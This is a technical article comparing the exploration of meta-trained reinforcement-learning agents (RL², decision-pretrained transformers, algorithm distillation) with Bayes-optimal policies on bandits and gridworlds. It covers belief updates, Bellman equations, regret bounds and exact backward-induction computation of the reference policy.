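# Comparing the exploration of meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal policies

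## Background: meta-training, beliefs and the best way to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task of the same kind quickly. In the memory-based form, the agent's weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to each new task only through its memory. It begins every task without knowing something important, such as which of several options gives the most reward, and must take actions to find out. Its exploration is normally difficult to judge because nobody knows how much reward the best possible exploration would have produced. But when researchers choose the distribution of tasks and keep the tasks simple, they can compute the Bayes-optimal policy. This is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected return, or total reward, to an agent that does not know which task it faces. A trained agent's shortfall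 against this policy is a clearly defined measure of its performance, and the field has few such measures. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that papers often illustrate their performance measures informally and rarely define them mathematically, which makes it hard to compare methods fairly.

### Bandits and gridworlds

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, each of which pays out at random and at a rate the agent does not know. Pulling an arm changes what the agent knows but not the payout rates. In a Bernoulli bandit, every pull pays either 1 or 0, and arm *a* pays 1 with some fixed probability μ_a. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, give the example of a decision-maker who has two biased coins and twenty flips to divide between them, and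 wants to see as many heads as possible. Each flip of the worse coin slightly lowers the expected number of heads, and what the decision-maker learns from it can only help in choosing the remaining flips.

In a gridworld, the agent's position also matters, because it moves one cell at a time and where it can go next depends on where it is. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a 5×5 board on which the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal in an unknown cell. At first, every candidate cell is equally likely to contain the goal. When the agent enters a cell and finds no goal, that cell's probability drops to zero and the remaining candidates stay equally likely. Exploration takes steps, and a search that revisits cells takes more of them. Every 15 steps the agent is reset to the starting corner but the goal stays in the same cell, so an agent that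 has found the goal can walk straight to it from then on.

### Meta-training

Meta-training starts from a task prior, the probability distribution from which training tasks are drawn. For a bandit, the prior might draw each arm's payoff rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and for the gridworld it might place the goal at random among the candidate cells. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the procedure as a loop. The training program resets the agent's memory to a fixed starting state, draws a task from the prior without revealing it, and lets the agent act for a set number of steps, feeding back the last action and its outcome at each step. It repeats this for a batch of tasks, adds up the loss, and only then adjusts the weights. Because the weights stay fixed within an episode, anything the agent learns about the current task must be stored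 in its memory. In a recurrent network, this memory is the vector of activations carried from step to step. In a transformer, it is the context, the record of the interaction so far, which the network reads again at every step.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) describes a recurrent agent as a state machine. With the weights fixed, one function turns the latest input and the old memory into a new memory. Another turns the same input and old memory into an output, such as a probability for each possible next action. Together, the two functions amount to a learning algorithm, which meta-training found by search.

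An agent may face one task for a single episode, as is usual with bandits, or for several, as on the board with the hidden goal. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) calls the whole encounter a trial. The agent's memory persists between episodes and returns to its starting state only when the task changes. The survey also separates two objectives that lead to different behaviour. Some researchers don't count the rewards from the first few episodes of a trial, so the agent can take risks while it explores. Others count every reward from the first step, so the agent must weigh each exploratory action against the reward it gives up. Only the second objective matches the usual definition of the Bayes-optimal policy, so a comparison that mixes the two objectives would show differences unrelated to the agent's quality.

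The same recipe scales to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training in which a program draws a task such as Minesweeper or Blackjack and the model plays several episodes, learning only from its context. The objective is expected cumulative reward over the task distribution. The model is evaluated on other tasks, including Mastermind and a maze. Exact comparison with an optimal policy requires a far smaller setting. The loss also matters, because training on return targets the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior, whereas algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers learn by imitation and can have other targets.

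### Beliefs and what the agent has to remember

The belief is the posterior distribution over tasks, which is the prior updated by Bayes' rule on everything the agent has seen in the current task. For a Bernoulli arm, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density at payoff rate μ is proportional to μ^(α−1)(1−μ)^(β−1). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. A success multiplies the density by μ and a failure multiplies it by 1−μ, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution. After *s* successes and *f* failures, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + *s*, β + *f*) (*Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors*, 2017). The mean of Beta(α, β), α/(α + β), is also the probability that the next pull succeeds under that belief.

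If the belief about an arm's success probability μ starts at Beta(1, 1) and the arm produces a success, a success and a failure, the belief moves to Beta(2, 1), then Beta(3, 1), then Beta(3, 2), and its mean goes from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75 and back to 0.6. The order of the outcomes affects the intermediate beliefs but not the final one, because every sequence with two successes and one failure has probability μ²(1−μ). The counts of successes and failures are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that determines the belief. They are also minimal, because under a fixed prior different pairs of counts always give different Beta distributions, so no coarser summary could determine the belief.

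Ortega and colleagues draw this as a diagram for coin tosses. Each state of the machine is a pair of counts, so head-then-tail and tail-then-head lead to the same state, and the tree of histories becomes a lattice. A two-armed Bernoulli bandit with twenty pulls has 4^20 possible histories, about a trillion, because each pull involves one of two arms and one of two outcomes, but the four counters can end in only 1,771 different configurations. In an episode of fixed length, the counters also give the number of pulls left, because they sum to the number already made.

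A network's memory need not match the belief exactly. Ortega and colleagues note that the training loss does not force the memory to be minimal, so it may hold distinctions the belief does not need, and training runs from different random seeds can produce different state machines. An agent can also sometimes act well without the full belief. On the last pull of an episode, for example, the best choice depends only on which arm has the higher mean.

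### The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Its defining property is that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. This property fails when the agent does not know its task, because the right action in a given cell of the gridworld then depends on which cells the agent has already searched. Including the agent's belief in the state restores the property. Duff and Barto trace this idea to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who published it in 1959. Researchers now call the formalism a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) and generally credit it to *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a doctoral thesis on how to collect and use information to maximize expected reward over an agent's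 whole interaction with an uncertain world.

A state of the BAMDP is a pair (*s*, *b*), or hyperstate, of an ordinary state *s* and a belief *b*. The expected reward of an action is the average of its rewards in the possible tasks, weighted by the belief, and the same weighting gives the probabilities of what happens next. Bayes' rule then fixes the new belief *b′*. If *n* steps remain, the highest expected return from a hyperstate obeys the Bellman equation

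$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,b,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',r}P(s',r\mid s,b,a)\,V_{n-1}(s',b')\Big],\qquad V_0=0.$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and in an episode of known length it can simply equal 1. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the maximising action in every hyperstate. On a Bernoulli bandit the ordinary state drops out. Writing *m_a* for the mean of the belief about arm *a*, and *b* with a superscript for the belief after a success (+) or a failure (−) on that arm, the equation becomes

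$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big[m_a+\gamma\,m_a\,V_{n-1}(b^{a+})+\gamma\,(1-m_a)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a-})\Big].$$

*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) numerically solves an equation of this kind for a bandit with two arms and two possible states of the world. It uses value iteration, which applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. For independent arms with discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, the Gittins index, a number computed separately for each arm, offers a shortcut. Most other problems are much harder. Duff describes a set of hyperstates that grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and this growth limits exact comparison to small bandits and gridworlds.

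### Three policies that are easy to confuse

A small example illustrates the equation. The agent knows that arm A gives a reward with probability 0.6. Arm B's reward probability is unknown, and the agent's belief about it is Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.5. The agent has four pulls left, without discounting.

The greedy policy always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. Here it pulls A four times, for an expected total reward of 2.4. Because it never pulls B, its belief about B never changes, and it would keep pulling A however long the episode lasted. Duff and Barto describe this weakness in what control theorists call certainty equivalence, which means replacing unknown quantities with their current means and acting as if those means were true, so an option that looks poor at first may never be tried, even if it is good.

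The Bayes-optimal policy pulls B first, which earns an expected 0.5. If the pull succeeds, which has probability 1/2, B's mean rises to 2/3 and the best use of the three remaining pulls earns an expected 2.067. If it fails, B's mean falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to A for an expected 1.8. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.067 + 0.5 × 1.8, or about 2.433, slightly more than the greedy policy earns.

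A policy that is optimal for the known task does better than either, because it is given B's true rate. With probability 0.6 that rate is below 0.6, and the policy pulls A. Otherwise it pulls B, whose rate then averages 0.8. Its expected return is therefore 0.68 per pull and 2.72 in total. No agent that starts without B's true rate can match this expected return, so Zintgraf and colleagues treat the known-task optimum as an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal return.

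| Policy | What it uses | First pull | Expected reward, 4 pulls | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the posterior mean | Current means only | A | 2.40 | 0.32 |
| Bayes-optimal | The belief and how it may change | B | 2.43 | 0.29 |
| Optimal for the known task | The true payoff rates | Whichever arm is better | 2.72 | 0 |

The last column gives regret, the reward lost against an agent that knows the task. On a bandit with *T* pulls it is the expected value of

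$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\big),$$

where μ* is the payoff rate of the best arm and *a_t* is the arm pulled at step *t*. One can take the expectation for a single fixed task or average over the prior as well, and the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps the two apart under the names of frequentist regret and Bayes risk. The table averages over the prior. Since the earnings of the informed agent do not depend on what the learner does, minimising average regret and maximising average return select the same policy. The minimum is still above zero. An agent with a regret of 0.29 in this example has made no mistake at all, and regret alone would not reveal that.

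How much worse the greedy policy does depends on the problem. In the hidden-goal gridworld it cannot get stuck in the same way, because entering an empty cell rules that cell out and makes the remaining candidates more likely to hold the goal. The policy keeps searching, but it heads for whatever looks best at the moment instead of planning an efficient sweep of the grid.

### Exploration without a bonus

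Many practical methods make an agent explore by adding a reward bonus for novelty or for reducing its uncertainty. The Bellman equation above has no such bonus, but its solution still explores because the agent sees the outcome of each pull before it chooses the next one.

On average, a pull of B does not raise the estimate of B. The mean starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages to 1/2. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) notes that this follows from Bayes' rule in general. The agent benefits from the pull because it can respond to the result. It stays with B after a success, and after a failure it drops B and collects 0.6 a pull instead of 1/3. The future-value term in the Bellman equation already includes this benefit, so a separate bonus would count it twice.

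By the same calculation, exploring is not worthwhile with three pulls left. Trying B first is worth 1.783 and staying with A is worth 1.8, so the Bayes-optimal policy stays with A. On the final pull, it always matches the greedy policy because there are no later choices that new information could improve. Resolving uncertainty has no value at any horizon if it could not change a later action. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot has reason to find out where the ingredients are, but not to study the decorations on the wall, however little it knows about them. An agent that received a bonus for all new information might inspect both.

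Exploration bonuses and other heuristics persist because computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is usually intractable. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) names optimism and posterior sampling as two common substitutes. Optimism favours actions whose value might turn out to be high, while posterior sampling draws one task from the belief and acts optimally for it. Unlike the Bayes-optimal policy, neither accounts for how the belief will change and how much those changes will be worth.

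Bayes-optimality is always relative to a prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states that the optimal actions of the BAMDP are the best course for a Bayesian agent with that prior belief. A greedy agent can still do better on an individual task. If B's true chance of reward is only one in ten, the greedy agent earns 2.4, while the Bayes-optimal agent gives up half a point on its first pull. The Bayes-optimal policy earns more on average over tasks drawn from the prior, and it would not pull B either if the prior made good values of B rare enough. A fair score for a meta-trained agent therefore needs a reference policy for the prior, horizon and discounting used in its training.

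## What each training method should converge to

A meta-trained agent can earn less reward than the Bayes-optimal policy even if nothing went wrong in its training. A training method's ideal end point is the policy that optimises its objective exactly, given unlimited data and a large enough network. For RL², which trains on reward, this is the Bayes-optimal policy. Decision-pretrained transformers and algorithm distillation train by imitation, and their ideal end points are usually other policies that earn less reward.

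### Training on reward: RL²

Yan Duan and colleagues introduced RL² in 2016. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on the total reward it collects over a whole trial, across many tasks. Write *p*(τ) for the prior probability of task τ and *r_t* for the reward at step *t*. The expected return of a policy π over *T* steps is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,\tau\Big],$$

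and the Bayes-optimal policy maximises it. The training loop replaces the sum over all tasks with an average over *N* tasks drawn from the prior:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t^{(n)}.$$

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al.) describes this kind of average as a Monte Carlo approximation of the Bayesian objective, in which an average over random samples replaces the exact sum.

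No step of the procedure applies Bayes' rule explicitly. The rule comes in through the sampling. Different tasks can produce the same history, and a network that receives the same history must give the same action probabilities in all of them. The best response to a history *h* is therefore the one that does best on average over the tasks that led to it, and those tasks turn up in training in the proportions

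$$p(\tau\mid h)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\prod_{k}P(o_k\mid\tau,h_k,a_k),$$

where *o_k* is what the agent observed after action *a_k*, and *h_k* is the history before that action. This is the belief. The probabilities of the agent's own actions do not appear, because the agent chose those actions without knowing the task, so they are the same for every τ and cancel.

In the earlier four-pull example, arm A succeeds at a known rate of 0.6 and arm B at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the training tasks in which a first pull of B succeeds, B's average rate is 2/3, because tasks with higher rates produce more successes. A network learning what to do after such a success therefore trains on tasks that are already distributed according to the posterior.

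Training on reward is harder than fitting a predictor, because generating the right training interactions would require already having the optimal policy. Ortega and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates action values and improves the policy at the same time. The network outputs a value *q*(*a*) for each action, and training moves the value of the action taken towards the reward received plus the value of the next action. The agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β*q*(*a*)). β starts at zero, which makes every action equally likely, and rises until the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value. Other reinforcement learning methods, such as policy gradients, also target the optimal policy.

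The argument holds under several conditions. The network must be able to represent the Bayes-optimal policy, including enough memory for a sufficient statistic of the history. The number of sampled tasks must be large, and the optimiser must reach the best policy, not just a good one. The memory must also start every trial in the same fixed state, so that it holds no information about the next task. Even then, optimality determines the agent's behaviour only after histories that the agent can reach. The Bayes-optimal policy in the four-pull example always starts with B, so what the network would do after a first pull of A has no effect on its return.

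If these conditions hold and the comparison uses the same prior, horizon and discounting as training, RL² should converge to the Bayes-optimal policy. Any remaining gap comes from the network or its training.

### Training on optimal actions: DPT

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, which learns from labels instead of rewards. To build one training example, a program draws a task, records a dataset *D* of interactions with it, picks a query state *s* and computes an action *a*\* that is optimal in that state for that task. The transformer reads *s* and *D* and outputs a probability for each action. Its loss is

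$$L(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}\log\pi(a^{*}\mid s,D_j)\Big],$$

where *D_j* contains the first *j* interactions, so the model practises on short records as well as long ones. In a new task the transformer starts with an empty dataset, samples each action from its output probabilities and adds the finished episode to the dataset. The labels are the expensive ingredient. On a bandit, the program simply looks up the arm with the highest payoff rate, but Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, point to the need for high-quality action labels as a drawback of DPT in general.

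The minimiser of this loss follows from a short calculation. Fix a query state and a dataset. Many tasks could have produced that dataset, and they disagree about the optimal action. Let *P*(*a* | *s*, *D*) be the probability that the label is *a*. The expected loss for this input is then

$$-\sum_a P(a\mid s,D)\log\pi(a\mid s,D)=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy *H*(*P*) does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from *P*, and it is zero only when the two agree. The best possible model therefore outputs

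$$\pi(a\mid s,D)=P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid D)\,\pi^{*}_{\tau}(a\mid s),$$

where π\*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. This is the posterior probability that action *a* is optimal. To sample from it is the same as to draw one task from the belief and take that task's optimal action, which is posterior sampling.

In the four-pull example, B is the better arm with probability 0.4, so a perfectly trained DPT model pulls B first four times in ten. The probability rises to 0.64 after a success on B and falls to 0.16 after a failure. It does not depend on the number of pulls left, so if B is still untried on the final pull, the ideal DPT model still pulls it four times in ten, while the Bayes-optimal policy pulls A. DPT's training label is the best arm for an agent that already knows the task. The label does not reflect the value of the information gained from a pull, so DPT explores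 only because its predictions are uncertain.

The model must sample its actions, because always taking the most probable one would make it choose A on every pull, as the greedy policy does. Lee and colleagues take the most probable action only when the dataset is fixed in advance and the agent no longer has to explore.

Ortega and colleagues had reached the same end point in 2019 with a recurrent agent. During training, the agent acts by its own policy, and an expert who knows the task supplies only the action used in the loss. They note that the trained agent is a Thompson sampler, which is optimal for predicting the expert's actions but not for collecting reward.

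### The posterior-sampling theorem

Lee and colleagues extend the calculation to whole episodes in their Theorem 1. The theorem states that, for any dataset *D* and any actual task, the trained model generates every sequence of states and actions with the same probability as a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution of tasks.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues justify this with a standard result for a finite set of candidate models *F* that contains the true distribution. With *N* training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared distance between the fitted and true probabilities is at most 8 log(|*F*|/δ)/*N*, so the error approaches zero as *N* grows. The theorem also assumes coverage, meaning the training data include every kind of input the model could receive.

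The remaining assumption is that the program collects datasets that are compliant, which Lee and colleagues define as each action depending only on the current state and the earlier data, and not on any further knowledge of the task. Random actions and the actions of an ordinary learning algorithm both meet this condition. So did the datasets in their main bandit experiments, where a program drew the frequency of each arm at random and added extra pulls of one randomly chosen arm. In a variant, the program used its knowledge of the task to give the extra pulls to the best arm, so those datasets were not compliant.

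Compliance matters because the training distribution defines its own posterior over tasks. If *q* is the rule that chose the actions in the dataset, this posterior is

$$p(\tau\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\tau)\prod_i q(a_i\mid s_i,D_{i-1},\tau)\,P(r_i,s'_i\mid s_i,a_i,\tau),$$

where *s′_i* is the state that followed action *a_i*. For compliant data *q* does not depend on τ, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary belief. When the program favours the best arm, *q* stays in the formula and the mere number of pulls of an arm becomes evidence that the arm is good. Lee and colleagues also prove that two compliant sources covering the same datasets lead to the same ideal model. A poor explorer can therefore supply the data without changing the end point.

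DPT needs a change to match posterior sampling on tasks with several steps per episode. Posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and follows that task's optimal policy until the episode ends. The original DPT sees only the current state and the dataset of finished episodes, so in effect it draws a new task at every step. In the hidden-goal gridworld, it might step left towards one possible goal and then right towards another. Ortega and colleagues warn of the same instability and suggest updating the posterior only after longer stretches, such as an episode. The version of DPT in the theorem also receives the states visited and actions taken in the current episode, and it trains on similar sequences labelled by the optimal policy of a single task. The two versions are equivalent in bandits, which have one state and one step per episode. For longer episodes, Lee and colleagues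 call the original DPT a convenient approximation.

The theorem gives DPT the known regret guarantees of posterior sampling. In tasks with *S* states and *A* actions, the average regret over *K* episodes of *H* steps grows no faster than *H*^(3/2) *S* √(*AK*), up to logarithmic factors, so regret per episode tends to zero as *K* grows. But an agent can satisfy such a bound and still needlessly lose reward in the first few episodes. This matters because exact comparisons with the Bayes-optimal policy involve short trials.

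### Training on learning histories: AD

Algorithm distillation copies a learner instead of an expert. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, start by running a reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, separately on many tasks. They save each complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. A transformer then learns to predict every action in these histories from what came before it:

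$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log\pi\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here *n* indexes the histories, *h* is the earlier history and *o_t* is the current observation. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context and fills it with its own interactions. The context must span several episodes because the improvement the transformer is trained to copy happens across episodes.

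The calculation for DPT also applies to AD, with the source algorithm's next action as the label. The minimiser gives each action the same probability as the source algorithm would after the same history, so AD should ideally converge to the source algorithm.

For their bandit experiments, Laskin and colleagues trained AD on histories from an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average observed reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more, and in the version that Lee and colleagues use as a baseline, it is √(1/*n*) after *n* pulls. This rule uses neither the task prior nor the number of pulls left, so a perfect copy ignores both, even though its training tasks came from that prior. DPT, however, can exploit structure that its data-collecting algorithm ignores. Lee and colleagues proved this of the ideal DPT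 model in linear bandits, where a few numbers describe each arm and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. They collected the data with a Thompson sampler that ignores this structure. A perfect AD model trained on the same histories would ignore the structure, as the sampler did. AD would converge to the Bayes-optimal policy only if its source algorithm were Bayes-optimal.

Researchers often want AD to learn faster than its source. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode of a history, so the transformer saw larger improvements between neighbouring episodes and learned to make them. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes the trade-off in keeping one episode in every *k*. If *k* is too high, the histories become sparse and in-context learning becomes unstable. If it is too low, training takes much more computation and the agent may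 need more experience in each new task. Lee and colleagues used AD as a baseline and trained it to predict the source's actions *k* episodes later. They got their best gridworld results with *k* = 100, the largest value they tried.

Some of the speed-up occurs even without thinning. Laskin's team ran its gridworld experiments with a source algorithm whose 100 parallel actors share what they learn, and saved a separate history for each actor. A transformer that copies one actor improves at that actor's pace without needing experience from the other 99.

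Both shortcuts change what training converges to. An action in a thinned history depends on episodes that the transformer never saw, and an action by one parallel actor depends on the experience of the others. The policy that minimises the training loss is then the source's average behaviour given the incomplete record, which need not match any known algorithm. A comparison on a bandit is cleaner if the transformer trains on complete histories from a source that acts alone.

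### A common framework for imitation

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, treat these methods as cases of one procedure. A context algorithm interacts with a sampled task and produces a trajectory. An expert algorithm then labels each step with an action, and it may use information that the context algorithm lacked. The transformer learns to predict the labels from the history up to each step. Its ideal end point is the conditional expectation of the expert given that history,

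$$\pi_{\mathrm{end}}(a\mid h,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{expert}}(a\mid\text{task, full trajectory})\;\big|\;h,s\big].$$

In words, the model averages the expert's behaviour over everything the expert could see and the model cannot.

| Method | What the expert's label depends on | Ideal end point |
|---|---|---|
| AD | The history so far | The source algorithm |
| DPT | The task itself | Posterior sampling |
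| Approximate DPT | The full trajectory, including later steps | Posterior sampling, if the labels follow the posterior over optimal actions |

Approximate DPT is for tasks whose optimal action is unknown. A program that always labels a trajectory with the arm that looks best at the end would not meet the condition in the last row, because the posterior usually leaves some probability on the other arms.

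Lin and colleagues also bound the distance between a trained model and its end point. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and *n* is the number of training trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\big|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{end}})\big|\le c\,T^{2}\sqrt{R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The constant *c* is universal, 𝒩 measures the capacity of the class of networks, and ε measures how badly the best network in the class represents the end point. The factor *R* compares the trajectories that the end point would produce with those that the context algorithm did produce. For AD the two are the same, so *R* equals 1. For DPT *R* can be large, because it averages a product of probability ratios over all *T* steps. A good context algorithm does not change DPT's end point, but it can lower *R* and so reduce the number of trajectories needed.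 A poor source algorithm harms AD more, because a faithful copy of that algorithm performs no better than the algorithm itself, however much data is used.

For linear bandits whose arms have *d* features, the framework gives a complete regret bound. The source here is a slightly randomised version of LinUCB, a form of UCB for such bandits. An AD model trained on its histories has an average regret of at most order

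$$d\sqrt{T}\log T+T^{2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the regret of the source algorithm, which more training data cannot reduce. The second is the regret added by copying that algorithm imperfectly from *n* trajectories. DPT has a bound of the same form, with Thompson sampling's regret in the first term and an extra factor of √*R* in the second.

The form of these bounds is more useful than their size. With the network capacity that Lin and colleagues assume for *A* arms, the second term falls to the level of the first only when *n* reaches roughly *T*^6.5 *A*³. This is the worst case, and real models may need far fewer trajectories. The bounds also describe the exact optimum of the training objective and do not show that gradient descent finds it. The paper does construct transformers that approximate LinUCB and Thompson sampling on linear bandits, which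 shows that suitable networks exist.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A simpler method is to record an expert who knows each task and train a transformer to continue the recordings, but this generally fails. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the expert chooses each box half of the time and that the prize always follows.

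Now the model has to act without the expert's knowledge. It picks a box at random, say the first. In the recordings, the expert chose the first box only when it held the prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The error lies in how the model updates its belief after an action *a* and an observation *o*. The two candidate rules are

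$$\text{conditioning:}\quad p(\tau\mid a,o)\propto p(\tau)\,P(a\mid\tau)\,P(o\mid\tau,a),$$

$$\text{intervening:}\quad p(\tau\mid do(a),o)\propto p(\tau)\,P(o\mid\tau,a).$$

An observer watching the expert should condition on the expert's actions, because they reveal something about the task. An agent that chose an action without knowing the task should instead treat it as an intervention from outside, written *do*(*a*), which removes the factor *P*(*a* | τ) from its update. The agent then learns about the task from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

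Ortega and colleagues also simulate a five-armed bandit whose best arm pays with probability 0.75 and whose other arms each pay with probability 0.25. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Under conditioning, each pull of an arm multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, the odds are then multiplied by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double overall, so the model becomes more confident in an arm each time that arm fails. Under intervening, the same failure cuts the odds to a third of their previous value.

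The example shows three runs of twenty pulls for each rule. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled mainly on a wrong arm, and in one of these the model pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and collected five rewards. With intervening, all three runs moved towards the best arm. Six runs are only an illustration, but the odds calculation shows that the failure is systematic. A larger model or more recordings would not remove it, because the model would only learn the wrong conditional probability more accurately.

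*Shaking the foundations* proposes counterfactual teaching as the remedy. During training, the agent acts by its own policy, and the expert then shows the right action. The loss uses the expert's action, while the agent's action goes into the history. Recordings alone cannot supply this signal, because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the agent's action does not help, since it may come from a different task.

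DPT avoids this problem by choosing the dataset's actions with a rule that doesn't depend on hidden knowledge of the task, and using the expert's knowledge only for the labels. This condition on the actions, called compliance, makes *P*(*a* | τ) cancel, so conditioning and intervening give the same belief. Building the training set requires knowing each task, but it doesn't require an expert who responds to the agent during training.

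The multi-step version of DPT benefits from the same effect. Within an episode, it treats its earlier actions as if the optimal policy for one task had produced them, which keeps it on a single sampled task. After the episode, its actions enter the dataset, where they no longer count as evidence.

AD on complete histories is also safe, because the source algorithm knows nothing about the task beyond its own history. The guarantee weakens when histories are thinned or come from parallel actors, because the actions then carry some information from outside the history. Laskin and colleagues included a baseline trained only on expert trajectories, and it failed to explore in most of their environments, as expected from this argument. Delusion does little harm when the observations soon identify the task, but in a bandit with noisy rewards they don't.

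### Splitting the return gap

Let π\* now stand for the Bayes-optimal policy over the task prior, π_end for the ideal end point of the training method and π̂ for the trained agent. Then

$$\underbrace{J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{return gap}}=\underbrace{J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\mathrm{end}})}_{\text{due to the objective}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{\mathrm{end}})-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{due to training}}.$$

The part due to the objective is never negative, because no policy that lacks knowledge of the task has a higher *J* than π\*. It is zero for RL² under matching conditions, and longer training does not change it for DPT and AD. The part due to training comes from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, and it can be positive or negative. In the four-pull example, the ideal DPT model has an expected return of 2.325, compared with 2.433 for the Bayes-optimal policy, so the objective's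 part is 0.108. A badly fitted model that always chose A would have an expected return of 2.400, so its training part would be −0.075 and its return gap only 0.033. Its return would be higher than that of the ideal DPT model, and only a comparison of its action probabilities with those of posterior sampling would reveal the poor fit.

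## Computing the Bayes-optimal reference policy

Measuring an agent's return gap requires the Bayes-optimal return, J(π\*), and judging its individual choices also requires the optimal action after each history. For a Bernoulli bandit with two arms, a short program can compute both exactly. With more arms, the calculation soon becomes too large, though some of these larger problems can still be solved exactly with the Gittins index. For the rest, researchers must use a planner or a bound, which supports weaker conclusions about the agent.

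### Backward induction over counts

The counts of successes and failures determine the belief, so the program needs only one value for each combination of counts. With two arms, a state is (*s*₁, *f*₁, *s*₂, *f*₂), where *s_a* and *f_a* are the successes and failures seen so far on arm *a*. These counts and the prior determine *m_a*, the mean of the belief about arm *a*.

Backward induction starts at the end of the episode. Every state whose counts add up to the number of pulls *T* has a value of zero, because no reward remains. The program then goes through all states with one pull left, then all states with two left, and so on back to the first pull. In each state it applies the Bellman equation for Bernoulli bandits from the background section. The expression inside the maximum, *Q_a*, is the value of pulling arm *a*. It depends only on *m_a*, the discount factor and the already computed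 values of two later states, one with an extra success on that arm and one with an extra failure. The arm with the highest *Q* is the optimal action, and the value of the state with no pulls is J(π\*).

With two arms and *T* pulls there are C(*T*+4, 4) states, the number of ways to choose 4 items from *T*+4. For 20 pulls there are 10,626 states, of which 1,771 are final and 8,855 require a decision. With *K* arms the number is C(*T*+2*K*, 2*K*), which grows quickly with *K*. Five arms and 500 pulls give about 3 × 10²⁰ states, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 2.4 billion terabytes.

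The two-armed problem can be solved exactly for many more pulls than many researchers assume. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) lists the problem's intractability as a myth. Published exact solutions had rarely gone beyond about 200 pulls, although computers had improved enormously since the first solutions. *BinaryBandit* (Jacko, 2019) describes a program that overwrites the values of each round with those of the next, so it never holds the whole table in memory. On an ordinary computer, it takes 2.8 seconds to find the optimal return and first action for 300 pulls, a problem with about 350 million states. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it can reach 4,440 pulls this way, or 1,440 if it also has to store the optimal action for every state.

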